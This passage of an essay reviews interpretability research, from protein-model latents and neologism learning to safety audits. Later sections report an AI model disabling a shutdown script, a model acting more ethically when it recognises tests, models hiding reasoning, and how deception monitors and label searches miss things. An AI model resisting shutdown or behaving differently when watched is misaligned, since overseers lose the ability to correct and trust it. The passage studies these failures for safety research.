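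Even a repeatable difference in fragment length might have nothing to do with the brain. Liu and colleagues explain that the type of collection tube and any delay in processing the blood can change the lengths. A meal can also change them. Half an hour after healthy people ate, the share of short fragments in their blood had risen, and after two hours the trend had reversed. If patients and healthy volunteers gave blood at different times of day, a classifier could pick up the difference. Goodfire ranked the measures within each person to reduce the effects of handling, but acknowledges that fragment length could still reflect how researchers collected the data.

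In its more modest description of the work, Goodfire says interpretability helped it decide which hypothesis to test. This seems fair, because the researchers had expected methylation to matter most and the latents gave them a reason to look elsewhere.

### What an algorithm saw in defendants' faces

Researchers can also ask ordinary people to name the pattern. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how American judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial. An algorithm given only a defendant's photograph accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in these decisions, and the researchers wanted to know which facial features it used.

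The researchers used an image generator to make realistic artificial faces. They gradually altered a face to raise or lower the algorithm's predicted chance of jail, then showed people the two versions side by side. After seeing many pairs, people described the faces with a lower predicted chance of jail as "well-groomed". The researchers then made pairs that differed in the prediction but not in grooming, and people described the faces with the lower prediction as "heavy-faced".

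Other participants rated real photographs for these properties, and their ratings helped predict the judges' decisions. Experts had not known about the patterns, and neither the defendants' demographics nor facial traits from earlier psychology research explained them. The ratings can't prove that judges react to grooming itself, because well-groomed defendants may differ from others in ways that a judge sees in court but a photograph doesn't show.

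This result is strong on novelty and confirmation, but Ludwig and Mullainathan used the algorithm's predictions to decide how to change the pictures and didn't examine activations or latents. The retinal research described earlier also started from a network's predictions.

The procedure may still be useful for studying a model's internals. A researcher could alter pictures to raise or lower a single unlabelled latent, instead of the final prediction, and ask people what had changed. As with grooming, the researcher could then hold fixed each property that people named and repeat the process to see what remained.

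### Latents that match nothing

Published successes in biology give a distorted picture of what the models contain, because researchers most easily recognise latents that match something they already know. In *InterPLM*, fewer than 20% of latents across the layers matched Swiss-Prot concepts. The rest might include unknown biology, but they might also include noise, mixtures of several features, or known biology missing from the database.

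A latent that matches nothing in a database may represent an undiscovered motif or no motif at all, and databases are often too incomplete to show which. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that by 2025 the main database of short protein motifs contained only about 350 of them, because finding one by experiment takes a lot of work.

Simon and Zou tried to describe latents beyond those matched to the Swiss-Prot database by giving example proteins to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model. For 1,200 randomly selected latents, Claude then used its descriptions to predict how strongly other proteins would activate each one. The typical correlation between predicted and real values was 0.72. Claude described latents about equally well whether or not they matched Swiss-Prot.

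This is encouraging, but the test was easier than it sounds. Claude saw information about each protein from the database, so a description that only named the right family of proteins could score well. Claude also had to predict only a latent's highest activity in each protein, not which amino acids were responsible. The researchers left out latents that too few proteins strongly activated, and some undiscovered patterns may well be rare. One of the latents without a Swiss-Prot match responded to a shape that biologists call a hexapeptide beta helix, so a pattern without a database label can still have a name.

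New candidates also tend not to be tested in the laboratory. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* examined a model that predicts how much heat a nanobody, a small fragment of an antibody, can withstand. Some latents pointed to known causes of stability and others to amino acids that nobody had linked to it. The study calls these amino acids candidates, and experts still had to read through examples to find out what each latent meant.

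Researchers can use mutation experiments to check latents without naming them first. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* chose latents that matched known labels, such as the place where a protein binds the fuel molecule ATP. Mutations that weakened such a latent at more positions did more damage to the protein's function in laboratory tests. The comparison doesn't depend on the labels, so researchers could repeat it with latents that don't match any known label.

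They would need two controls. Latents from a model with shuffled weights would show how often such a link arises by chance. Mutations at positions that evolution has preserved well tend to do damage anyway, so the second control would compare mutations at equally preserved positions. An unmatched latent that still predicted the damage under both controls would be worth investigating, even if nobody could yet say what it meant.

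### New facts in old terms

The cases differ in which of the four tests they pass.

| Case | Found in the internals | In human terms | Unknown before | Confirmed without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's law from orbits | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dark matter formula | Yes | Yes | Yes | In simulations only |
| Missing protein labels | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Suggested binding sites | Yes | Yes | Possibly | No |
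| Prophage latent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| DNA fragments in Alzheimer's | Yes | Yes | In part | Weakly, in 25 people |
| Defendants' faces | Indirectly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the dark matter formula passes all four tests, and only if simulated data are enough for the last one. The work on defendants' faces would pass if the first test were looser. The Alzheimer's result could also pass if a larger study that carefully controlled how researchers collect the blood confirmed the particular measures Goodfire found.

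None of these cases has clearly produced a new concept. Fragment length, prophages, binding sites and mass were already familiar, and the discoveries or possible discoveries are new facts about them. "Heavy-faced" comes closest, because people had to find a phrase for something they had not thought to look for. But anyone can understand the phrase at once.

This is partly because the second test requires researchers to put a pattern into human terms, which is easiest when the terms already exist. If a latent in a protein model tracked a real property that no biologist could describe, it would fail the test however useful the property was. AlphaZero's vaguely described chess concepts have the same problem. For a feature like that to count as a discovery, people would have to learn to recognise it and then name it.

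## Can people learn a machine concept that has no word?

People could also name a feature before they understand it. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining a new word, or neologism, for a machine's concept and then learning the word's meaning by using it.

Some researchers treat interpretability as a communication problem. Chess players can discuss a game quickly because they have words such as "fork" and "pin", which they developed by playing and talking together. People and models have no such shared vocabulary. They would need words that convey human concepts to models and machine concepts to people.

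### What makes a new word useful

A useful word is specific enough to be informative and general enough to be reused. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one person's table would hardly ever apply, while "thing" applies to almost everything, so a listener learns very little from it. Hewitt and colleagues see the same extremes in AI research, and a good neologism would fall between them. A full account of every calculation in a network is too detailed to reuse, and a test of its outputs is too coarse to explain much.

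A new word may also keep people from assuming that a machine concept matches a familiar human one. Researchers found a neuron that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment. An index number would be just as good a reminder, so a word is more useful only if people can put it in sentences and learn from the results.

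Researchers tested whether a new word could help control the length of responses from Google's Gemma. When asked for 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, Gemma never met the limits on the test questions. The researchers then trained a new word on pairs of responses, one of the right length and one not, and used it in place of "ensure" in the request. Many more responses then met the limits.

A second word was a request for variety. When Gemma guesses a number from 1 to 9, it usually picks 5 or 7, so even with 100 guesses it finds the right number only about 20% of the time. With ten random guesses, it would find the number 69% of the time (1 − (8/9)¹⁰). The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

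The first two words taught a human concept to a model, while a third was meant to teach people one of the model's concepts. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 when the prompt asked for "extremely" good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when it asked for the opposite. Gemma refused when asked for the opposite kind of tiramisu recipe, and refusals were often its lowest-scoring answers. This reveals something about Gemma, but plain English can already express it.

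### Teaching the word and asking what it means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly on a small version, Gemma-3-4B. It has five steps:

1. Add a token to the model's vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it at the model's input. The new embedding starts as a copy of one for an unrelated word, such as "accurate".
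2. Add "Give me a ~ answer" to ordinary questions, with the new token in place of the squiggle. Pair each question with an answer that shows the concept and one that is typical of the model.
3. Train only the new embedding, so that the first kind of answer becomes more likely. The rest of the model stays frozen and behaves as before whenever the word is absent.
4. Ask the model what the word means. The researchers call its reply a self-verbalization.
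5. Put that reply into a prompt in place of the word, and measure whether it has the same effect. This is plug-in evaluation.

The score for a word or description is

(x − b) / (t − b),

where x is the average result it produces, b is the model's usual result and t is the average in the training answers. Gemma usually wrote 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for "single sentence" averaged 1.2. A description that cut Gemma's answers to 22 sentences would therefore score about 50%.

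| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did well, but Gemma didn't write them alone. It answered twelve questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into one instruction. Gemini could also see how Gemma behaved while answering. For example, Gemma's replies about the "like" word were full of "like", and the researchers suspect that Gemini's description drew on this repetition as well as Gemma's explanation of the word.

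A description can also score well and be inaccurate. The training answers for the "wrong answers" concept were factually incorrect or badly flawed, but the description that scored 127% was an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters. A judge would mark both "banana" and a confident false date as wrong, although they are different kinds of wrong answer. Plug-in evaluation shows that a description changes the measured behaviour, but it doesn't show that the description captures the concept.

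All seven concepts were also human ones, and the researchers had used English instructions to produce the training answers. This let them check the results, but it means the concepts could be expressed without the new words. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared new words with plain instructions on another small model, Mistral 7B. Both scored about 95% for short answers, but for child-friendly answers the instruction scored 86% and the new word 69%.

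One of the words that Hewitt and colleagues trained is closer to a machine concept. They used it to request answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. When the prompt contained the new word, 67% of answers met this standard, compared with 28% when it contained five examples instead. No everyday word covers this property, although a technical phrase does. The plug-in tests covered only the seven simpler concepts, so they don't show whether the model could have explained this one.

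### What is a "lack" answer?

In an early, informal experiment with the single-sentence word, the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Its output included "lack" and described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". This etymology was false, since the researchers had just created the word.

They tried "lack" anyway. When they asked Gemma for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer", it listed the ingredients in one-word sentences and ended with "Repeat." Across their questions, the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, a score of about 65% on the formula above. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a tiramisu recipe in four short sentences. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, says that asking for a single sentence doesn't produce the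 same terse tone in Gemma's answers. By that measure, "lack" describes the trained word better than "single-sentence" does.

Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. But "lack" isn't evidence of a foreign concept, because everyone knows what a terse answer is. People only find it strange that the word is connected to terse answers. Someone who first hears "sick" used as praise similarly learns a new use of a word without learning a new concept.

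People may make the same connection. The researchers judged for themselves which synonyms were odd, and didn't test how other people would interpret "a lack answer". Some might well guess that it means an answer with most things left out. "Lack" wasn't unusually effective either. Asking for "a text answer" cut Gemma's average to 17.7 sentences, although "a record answer" had no effect. Google makes both Gemma and Gemini, so similar training could explain why they respond alike.

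Some other odd synonyms probably came from the existing words the researchers used as starting points for the new embeddings. The embedding for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The one for wrong answers started as a copy of "single", and its synonyms included "small" and "tiny".

Models sometimes invent words too. Park and colleagues' model described child-friendly answers with the word "poornessily", which it defined as making things simple and easy to understand. The researchers suspect this was a failed attempt to reproduce the trained word. The model also gave "simple" and "childlike" as synonyms, so English already had words for the concept.

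### Using a word without being able to explain it

A model can follow a new word without recognising what it stands for. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained words for unwanted behaviours, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, as part of a safety method. They tested whether a model could recognise new examples of the behaviour, and whether it chose the same answer from a pair when the order was reversed. Words trained only through requests like "Give me a ~ answer" failed in 11 of 12 cases, while words trained on direct questions about the behaviour nearly always passed.

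A model that recognises examples of a word's meaning may still describe the word badly. With the better training, three larger models recognised and compared examples of reckless sports advice with at least 93% accuracy. The researchers then asked each model 90 times for one English word that captured the meaning. Qwen most often answered "imbalance" and answered "risky" only four times. Gemma's most common answers were "understand" and "lied". OLMo's were "entity" and "object", which are close to "thing", the word its embedding had started from.

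A model's description of itself is a hypothesis to test. A poor description doesn't mean that the concept is foreign to humans, since "reckless" would have been a good description here.

### Learning through conversation

Native speakers often use their language's grammar correctly without being able to teach the rules. Kim and colleagues compare models to such speakers in their proposal for agentic interpretability, in which a model helps a person understand it through a long conversation. The model keeps track of what the person knows and finds confusing, and offers explanations without waiting for the right question.

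Kim and colleagues imagine a chess model teaching a player a concept called "super_chess_37". If the player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, the model could design puzzles for that gap, explain the concept in stages and answer questions. The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, only saw AlphaZero's solutions. Kim and colleagues report no trial of their method.

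To test a learner, researchers define the concept as a function c = f(x, y), where x is an input to the model, y is its output and c is the value of the concept. The learner then predicts c for new cases. If the concept is a model's notion of a good response, for example, the learner predicts how the model rates responses that the lesson did not cover. If researchers can't obtain the true values of c, they must use a less direct measure, such as whether a chess player's rating improves.

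Conversation makes such experiments harder to control because every learner gets a different lesson. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for people during development. That would be quick, but it could exaggerate how easy a concept is to learn, since Gemini responded to "lack" immediately, without any teaching.

### Why test predictions?

People can feel that they understand a model when they don't. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports user studies of concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts before giving a final answer. Showing people the concepts made the models seem more interpretable and increased trust, but didn't always improve accuracy on the task. Lay participants could trust the models too much.

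Experts' judgements of explanations are also a weak guide. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models to explain why a chess engine preferred one move to another. Each explanation was a rule that is either true or false of a position. They gave the models four positions that followed from the better move and four from the weaker one. They then tested the rules on new positions, including near misses in which play began with the better move but later lost the advantage.

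A rule's score was its accuracy on the type of position it handled worst. One rule, "Black has a pawn on d6", separated the original examples but was also true of a near miss. Average scores ranged from 0.03 for Anthropic's Fable 5 to 0.17 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the models instead chose from rules they had already tested on 200,000 positions, Fable 5's score rose to 0.30.

Fifteen titled chess players compared pairs of explanations without knowing how the explanations had scored. They preferred the higher-scoring one 61% of the time (95% confidence interval 50% to 72%). A strong player can therefore like an explanation that fails on the next position. The study didn't test whether the players learned anything from the explanations.

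People can score well on a prediction test without having learned the concept. If the concept is absent from 90% of cases, someone who always answers "no" will be right 90% of the time. A learner may also be using a familiar concept that usually gives the same answer. For example, if a model tends to rate longer responses higher, someone who always chooses the longer of two might be right 85% of the time, so the test should include pairs of equal length.

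A learner who passes such a test may still be unable to define the concept, but that wouldn't matter under Schut and colleagues' definition, which requires a concept to be useful and transferable. A new word would give people a way to refer to something they can recognise but not describe.

### What if the teacher is wrong?

A teaching model may mislead people unintentionally, because models often can't explain their own behaviour. Gemma's Greek etymology is a harmless example. A prediction test can catch such mistakes, but only if the correct answers come from the network's measured behaviour or activations. If they come from the teaching model, people could learn the wrong concept and still get a perfect score.

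Deliberate deception is harder to handle, because a model could teach a concept accurately for ordinary cases and leave out certain rare ones. A random sample of test cases would probably miss the omission. Kim and colleagues accept that methods that inspect a model directly may be better for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two approaches by changing a model's activations during the conversation and checking its explanations against the known change.

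### Trials with people

Most work on neologisms has taught words to models. *Skill Neologisms* (2026), for example, proposes words that give a model new skills without changing its weights. Evidence that people can learn from machines comes mainly from other fields.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which people couldn't reliably work out a concept about relations from examples, but could apply it to new cases once they had a definition found by a program that learns logical rules. This is good evidence that a machine can teach people something they failed to learn alone, but a definition could convey this concept. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), participants watch a robot and then predict its route in a new environment, but what they learn, such as how strongly the robot avoids mud, also involves familiar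 ideas.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues' *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures how strongly the unsettled parts of a Go board depend on one another. Professionals' games after 2016 scored higher than earlier ones and closer to those of strong programs. The evidence is less direct than the title suggests, because the study analysed past games rather than running a trial, and the increase had begun around 2008, well before AlphaGo.

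No published trial appears to have taught people an unlabelled feature from inside a language model and then tested their predictions on new cases. The experiment with four chess grandmasters is still the closest.

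## How can researchers use a feature they cannot describe?

Researchers who check models for safety can't wait until people learn to recognise every unlabelled feature. Suppose a team wants to know whether a new model deceives its users. The team searches the labels of a million latents for "deception", "lying" and similar words, and finds that none of the matching latents is active in its test conversations. The model may be honest, but it may also deceive users through latents with other labels, latents with no label, or activity that the dictionary doesn't capture.

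### Why an empty search is weak evidence

A list of latents can be far from complete without any obvious sign of it. Bushnaq (2024) points out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, that an autoencoder might capture only half, or even a tenth, of a model's features and still raise the model's loss only slightly.

A unit's label can also leave out how the unit affects the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that makes the word "John" more likely, both for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated label is based on when the neuron is active and doesn't include the name, so searching the labels for "John" would miss it.

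A model might also deceive using only features that have other names. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions, each with two possible answers. When the researchers added a statement that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. The researchers traced the errors to latents for detecting harm and for refusal, which together kept the model from attending to the correct option. The user gets a wrong answer with no warning, but someone who searched only for latents labeled "deception" could easily overlook these.

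Researchers also have too many latent activations to read. According to Anthropic, even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of them, many about syntax or word choice. Its researchers therefore usually start with transcripts in which a model has already done something worrying, and look for important latents there. This is a sensible way to explain the worrying behavior, but it can't rule out problems that nobody has noticed.

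How reassuring an empty search should be depends on how often the search would find deception if it existed. If p is the probability of deception before the search and d is the chance of detecting it, the probability after an empty search is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is deceptive. Suppose also that, when a model is deceptive, the dictionary has a latent for the relevant computation 70% of the time, the label of such a latent matches the search terms 60% of the time, and the test conversations activate it 80% of the time. The search would then detect the deception about 34% of the time, and finding nothing would lower the probability of deception only from 20% to 14%. To get it below 1%, the search would have to detect deception about 96% of the time.

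Researchers can estimate the detection rate d by training hidden behaviours into models and asking colleagues to find them without being told what they are. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommends this kind of exercise as a test of understanding. Finding all of about 75 planted behaviours would be good evidence that d is at least 96%. But researchers can plant only behaviours they have thought of, and those usually have names. A search that finds nothing would also be stronger evidence if researchers checked what latents do as well as their labels, and examined the unlabelled latents that were active in the test conversations.

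### Working without a label

**Effects.** Researchers can describe a latent by what happens when they change it. If m is some measured behaviour, such as answering correctly, and v is the latent's direction, the effect of steering is

Δ = E[m(h + αv)] − E[m(h)],

where α sets the strength and is negative if the researchers want to suppress the latent. In the experiment with harmful requests, suppressing a single refusal latent raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%. The researchers had a label for this latent, but the measurement didn't depend on it. They could have recorded that suppressing an unlabelled latent restores correct answers after a statement of harmful intent, and used that fact. To use it safely, they would also need to test the latent in other settings, because the same direction might do something else there.

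If removing a latent has no effect, the model may still have been using it, because other parts of the model often compensate. Google DeepMind lists this "self-repair" among the obstacles to explaining a whole model. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that a latent's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it will change behaviour. This could help researchers choose which unlabelled latents to test.

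**Neighbours.** Researchers can also compare an unlabelled direction v with each labelled direction dᵢ, using the cosine similarity

cos(v, dᵢ) = v·dᵢ / (‖v‖ ‖dᵢ‖).

A latent that scores 0.6 with "apologies" and 0.5 with "uncertainty" is probably related to both, but the scores don't show how it differs from them. Some label will always score highest, even if none fits well. In a dictionary like the one for Gemma-2-9b, with 16,384 latents and 3,584 numbers per activation, the best match between random directions would score about 0.07, so a top score of 0.08 would mean very little.

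The neighbours can be words instead of latents. Shone and Dunlap interpreted what neurons add to the model's output using the J-lens, a tool based on the same word directions as the J-space. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in only about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. It groups similar activations, fits a separate lens to each group and largely discards the groups that give poor results. Both versions describe a direction only through words.

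Fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model unchanged, so researchers can save time by studying only what changed. One way is to train a single dictionary on the activations of both versions, which gives each latent a direction in each model. If a latent's direction has length a before fine-tuning and b afterwards, b/(a + b) is about 0.5 when the models share the latent and close to 1 when it is new. Researchers can then test the new latents by steering, whether or not they have labels.

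MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a method from May 2026 called Diff Mining. It extracts tokens that reveal what a model was fine-tuned to do, and either ranks them by frequency or sorts them into clusters. The method identified the subject of the fine-tuning better than earlier ways of comparing models. In models with planted biases, it found more than a third of the biases without searching for particular ones, but it may have missed more than half. A new feature with no name might also appear only as a puzzling group of tokens. And comparing a fine-tuned model with the original can't reveal a problem that the original already had.

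**Unusual activity.** A monitor can flag an activation for being unusual without interpreting it. Researchers collect activations from runs they trust and calculate the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers vary together. The distance of a new activation h from these runs is

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

Dividing by the usual variation lets a small change in a direction that rarely varies count for more than a large change in one that varies all the time. The monitor raises an alarm when D² passes a threshold.

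In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. An anomaly detector flagged the untruthful behaviour with an AUC of 0.95. A real problem would probably be harder to spot, because it might have no single trigger and might be rare. If 10 of a million conversations involve deception, a monitor that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will also raise about 1,000 false alarms. Many of these could be unusual requests. If the trusted runs used as the monitor's baseline already contain deception, the monitor will treat it as normal.

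A labelling system can decline to label a latent. It could keep a label only if the label predicts the latent's activity on new texts and near misses, mark every other latent "unexplained", and report its coverage, the share of latents it labelled. A safety team would then at least know how much it had not searched. Coverage should also take account of each latent's influence on the output, because a system that labels 90% of latents may still leave out a large part of the computation if the other 10% have most of the influence.

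The best coverage figure so far comes from neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and calls them poles. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In the *DECODE* study, the unexplained share was much larger, at 40% or more. But Cammarata warns that his estimates depend on how much weak activity is counted and on what qualifies as one job. The model has more than a million neurons, so even 2% is tens of thousands of poles.

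### Getting an answer in human terms

These methods let researchers find, suppress or monitor a feature, but sometimes they need a plain answer from the model, such as whether a medicine is safe. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the problem of getting such answers "eliciting latent knowledge". They wanted a model's answers to match the information it holds internally, even when people can't check those answers.

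In the main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, has learned to predict what the vault's camera will show. A second network, the reporter, reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer.

At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training. A direct translator reports what the predictor's activations encode about the diamond, while a human simulator reports what a person looking at the camera would believe. They disagree only if the person is mistaken, for example because a thief put a fake picture in front of the camera.

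| What happened | Camera picture | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief took it openly | Empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief took it and faked the picture | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

People can give the right training answers for the first two rows. For the third row, they would answer "yes" themselves, so adding such cases to the training data would teach the reporter to give the wrong answer.

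This becomes harder if the predictor's ontology, the things and properties it uses to represent the world, differs from ours. If some part of the predictor tracks the diamond, the translator only has to read it. But the predictor might represent the room in terms that don't include diamonds or even objects, and the translator would then need a long calculation to work out whether the diamond is there. Simulating a person who looks at a picture might take less calculation. In that case, training that favours simple reporters would favour the human simulator. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many training methods, including penalties for complexity, and for each they could describe a situation in which it might still produce the wrong reporter.

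Later experiments have made progress on an easier version of the problem. In Mallen and colleagues' models, probes could often find the right answer in the activations when the model's output was wrong. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. But the researchers already knew the right answers, and the questions used human concepts, so the experiment did not test whether a probe can translate concepts that humans don't have. Natural language autoencoders face a similar problem, because they could learn to describe what a reader would infer from a text instead of what the activation contains.

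The general problem is still open. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks can measure. They contrast this work with tasks that are hard to supervise, and give eliciting latent knowledge as an example.

### Full explanation or useful tools?

Some researchers want to explain a model's whole computation in human terms, while others want tools that work well on real tasks, even if nobody fully understands why.

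Google DeepMind's team gave up the first aim in 2025. In an interview that year with the podcast host Wiblin, Neel Nanda, whose earlier work explained the network that adds with dials, said the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. His team now wants researchers to judge a method by how well it does on a proxy task, a measurable problem on current models that stands in for a problem expected with future ones.

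The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behaviour because the model had become good at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in them. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used one pair of contrasting prompts to make a vector for the model's awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this vector from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the vector. But steering can have side effects, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that it is difficult to verify that a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness of the test.

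DeepMind's experience with autoencoders also supports using practical tests. The team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and mostly measured how well they reconstructed activations, which did not show what they were useful for. The team learned more from practical tests. It had expected probes built from a few latents to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not. Autoencoders were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for. This makes them more valuable for nameless features than for familiar ones, since researchers who know what they are looking for can collect labelled examples instead.

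Researchers can sometimes answer a question about a model without interpretability tools. DeepMind's researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions were the cause. When they added a sentence saying that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

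Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing its reasoning, so developers who read only the written reasoning may miss more. The team therefore wants to monitor activations directly, and natural language autoencoders have already revealed cases where a model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

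The two teams still work differently. According to DeepMind, Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not very helpful while he is working out what a model is doing.

The best argument for full explanation is that a tool can pass every available test and still fail on a problem nobody anticipated. DeepMind itself gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a benchmark made of such thoughts but miss strategic deception. Barez and colleagues likewise warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. Predicting what a model will do in a new situation is both a measurable task and a test of understanding. Researchers can therefore work on understanding the machine and improving the metric together, although the blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability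 Trap* argues that they should commit to one or the other.

Full explanation may also be more achievable than it looked in 2025. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He thinks most neurons that seem to detect several unrelated things started with one idea and extended to related ones, as when a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". After ordinary improvements to an old image network's design, he found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, reports that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its loss by only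 2.9%, according to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026).

These results weaken the case for giving up, but they don't yet show that a complete explanation is possible. Describing each neuron doesn't explain how thousands of them work together. Testingthewaters also points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on their unpublished designs, and that one original purpose of the field was to anticipate behaviour no one has seen. Labels tested on familiar texts may not help predict such behaviour.

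A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful, least of all within ten years. DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do, since most researchers prefer that kind of work. The two sides disagree about how to divide researchers' time, and neither claims that the other's work is worthless.

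Researchers can monitor or suppress a feature without being able to describe it, which is useful when no description exists. But Lindsey also wants interpretability to find the causes of harmful incidents and help developers explain them clearly to the public. If a company knows only that a certain feature was unusually active, it may be able to prevent the next incident, but it can't give the people affected an explanation they would understand.
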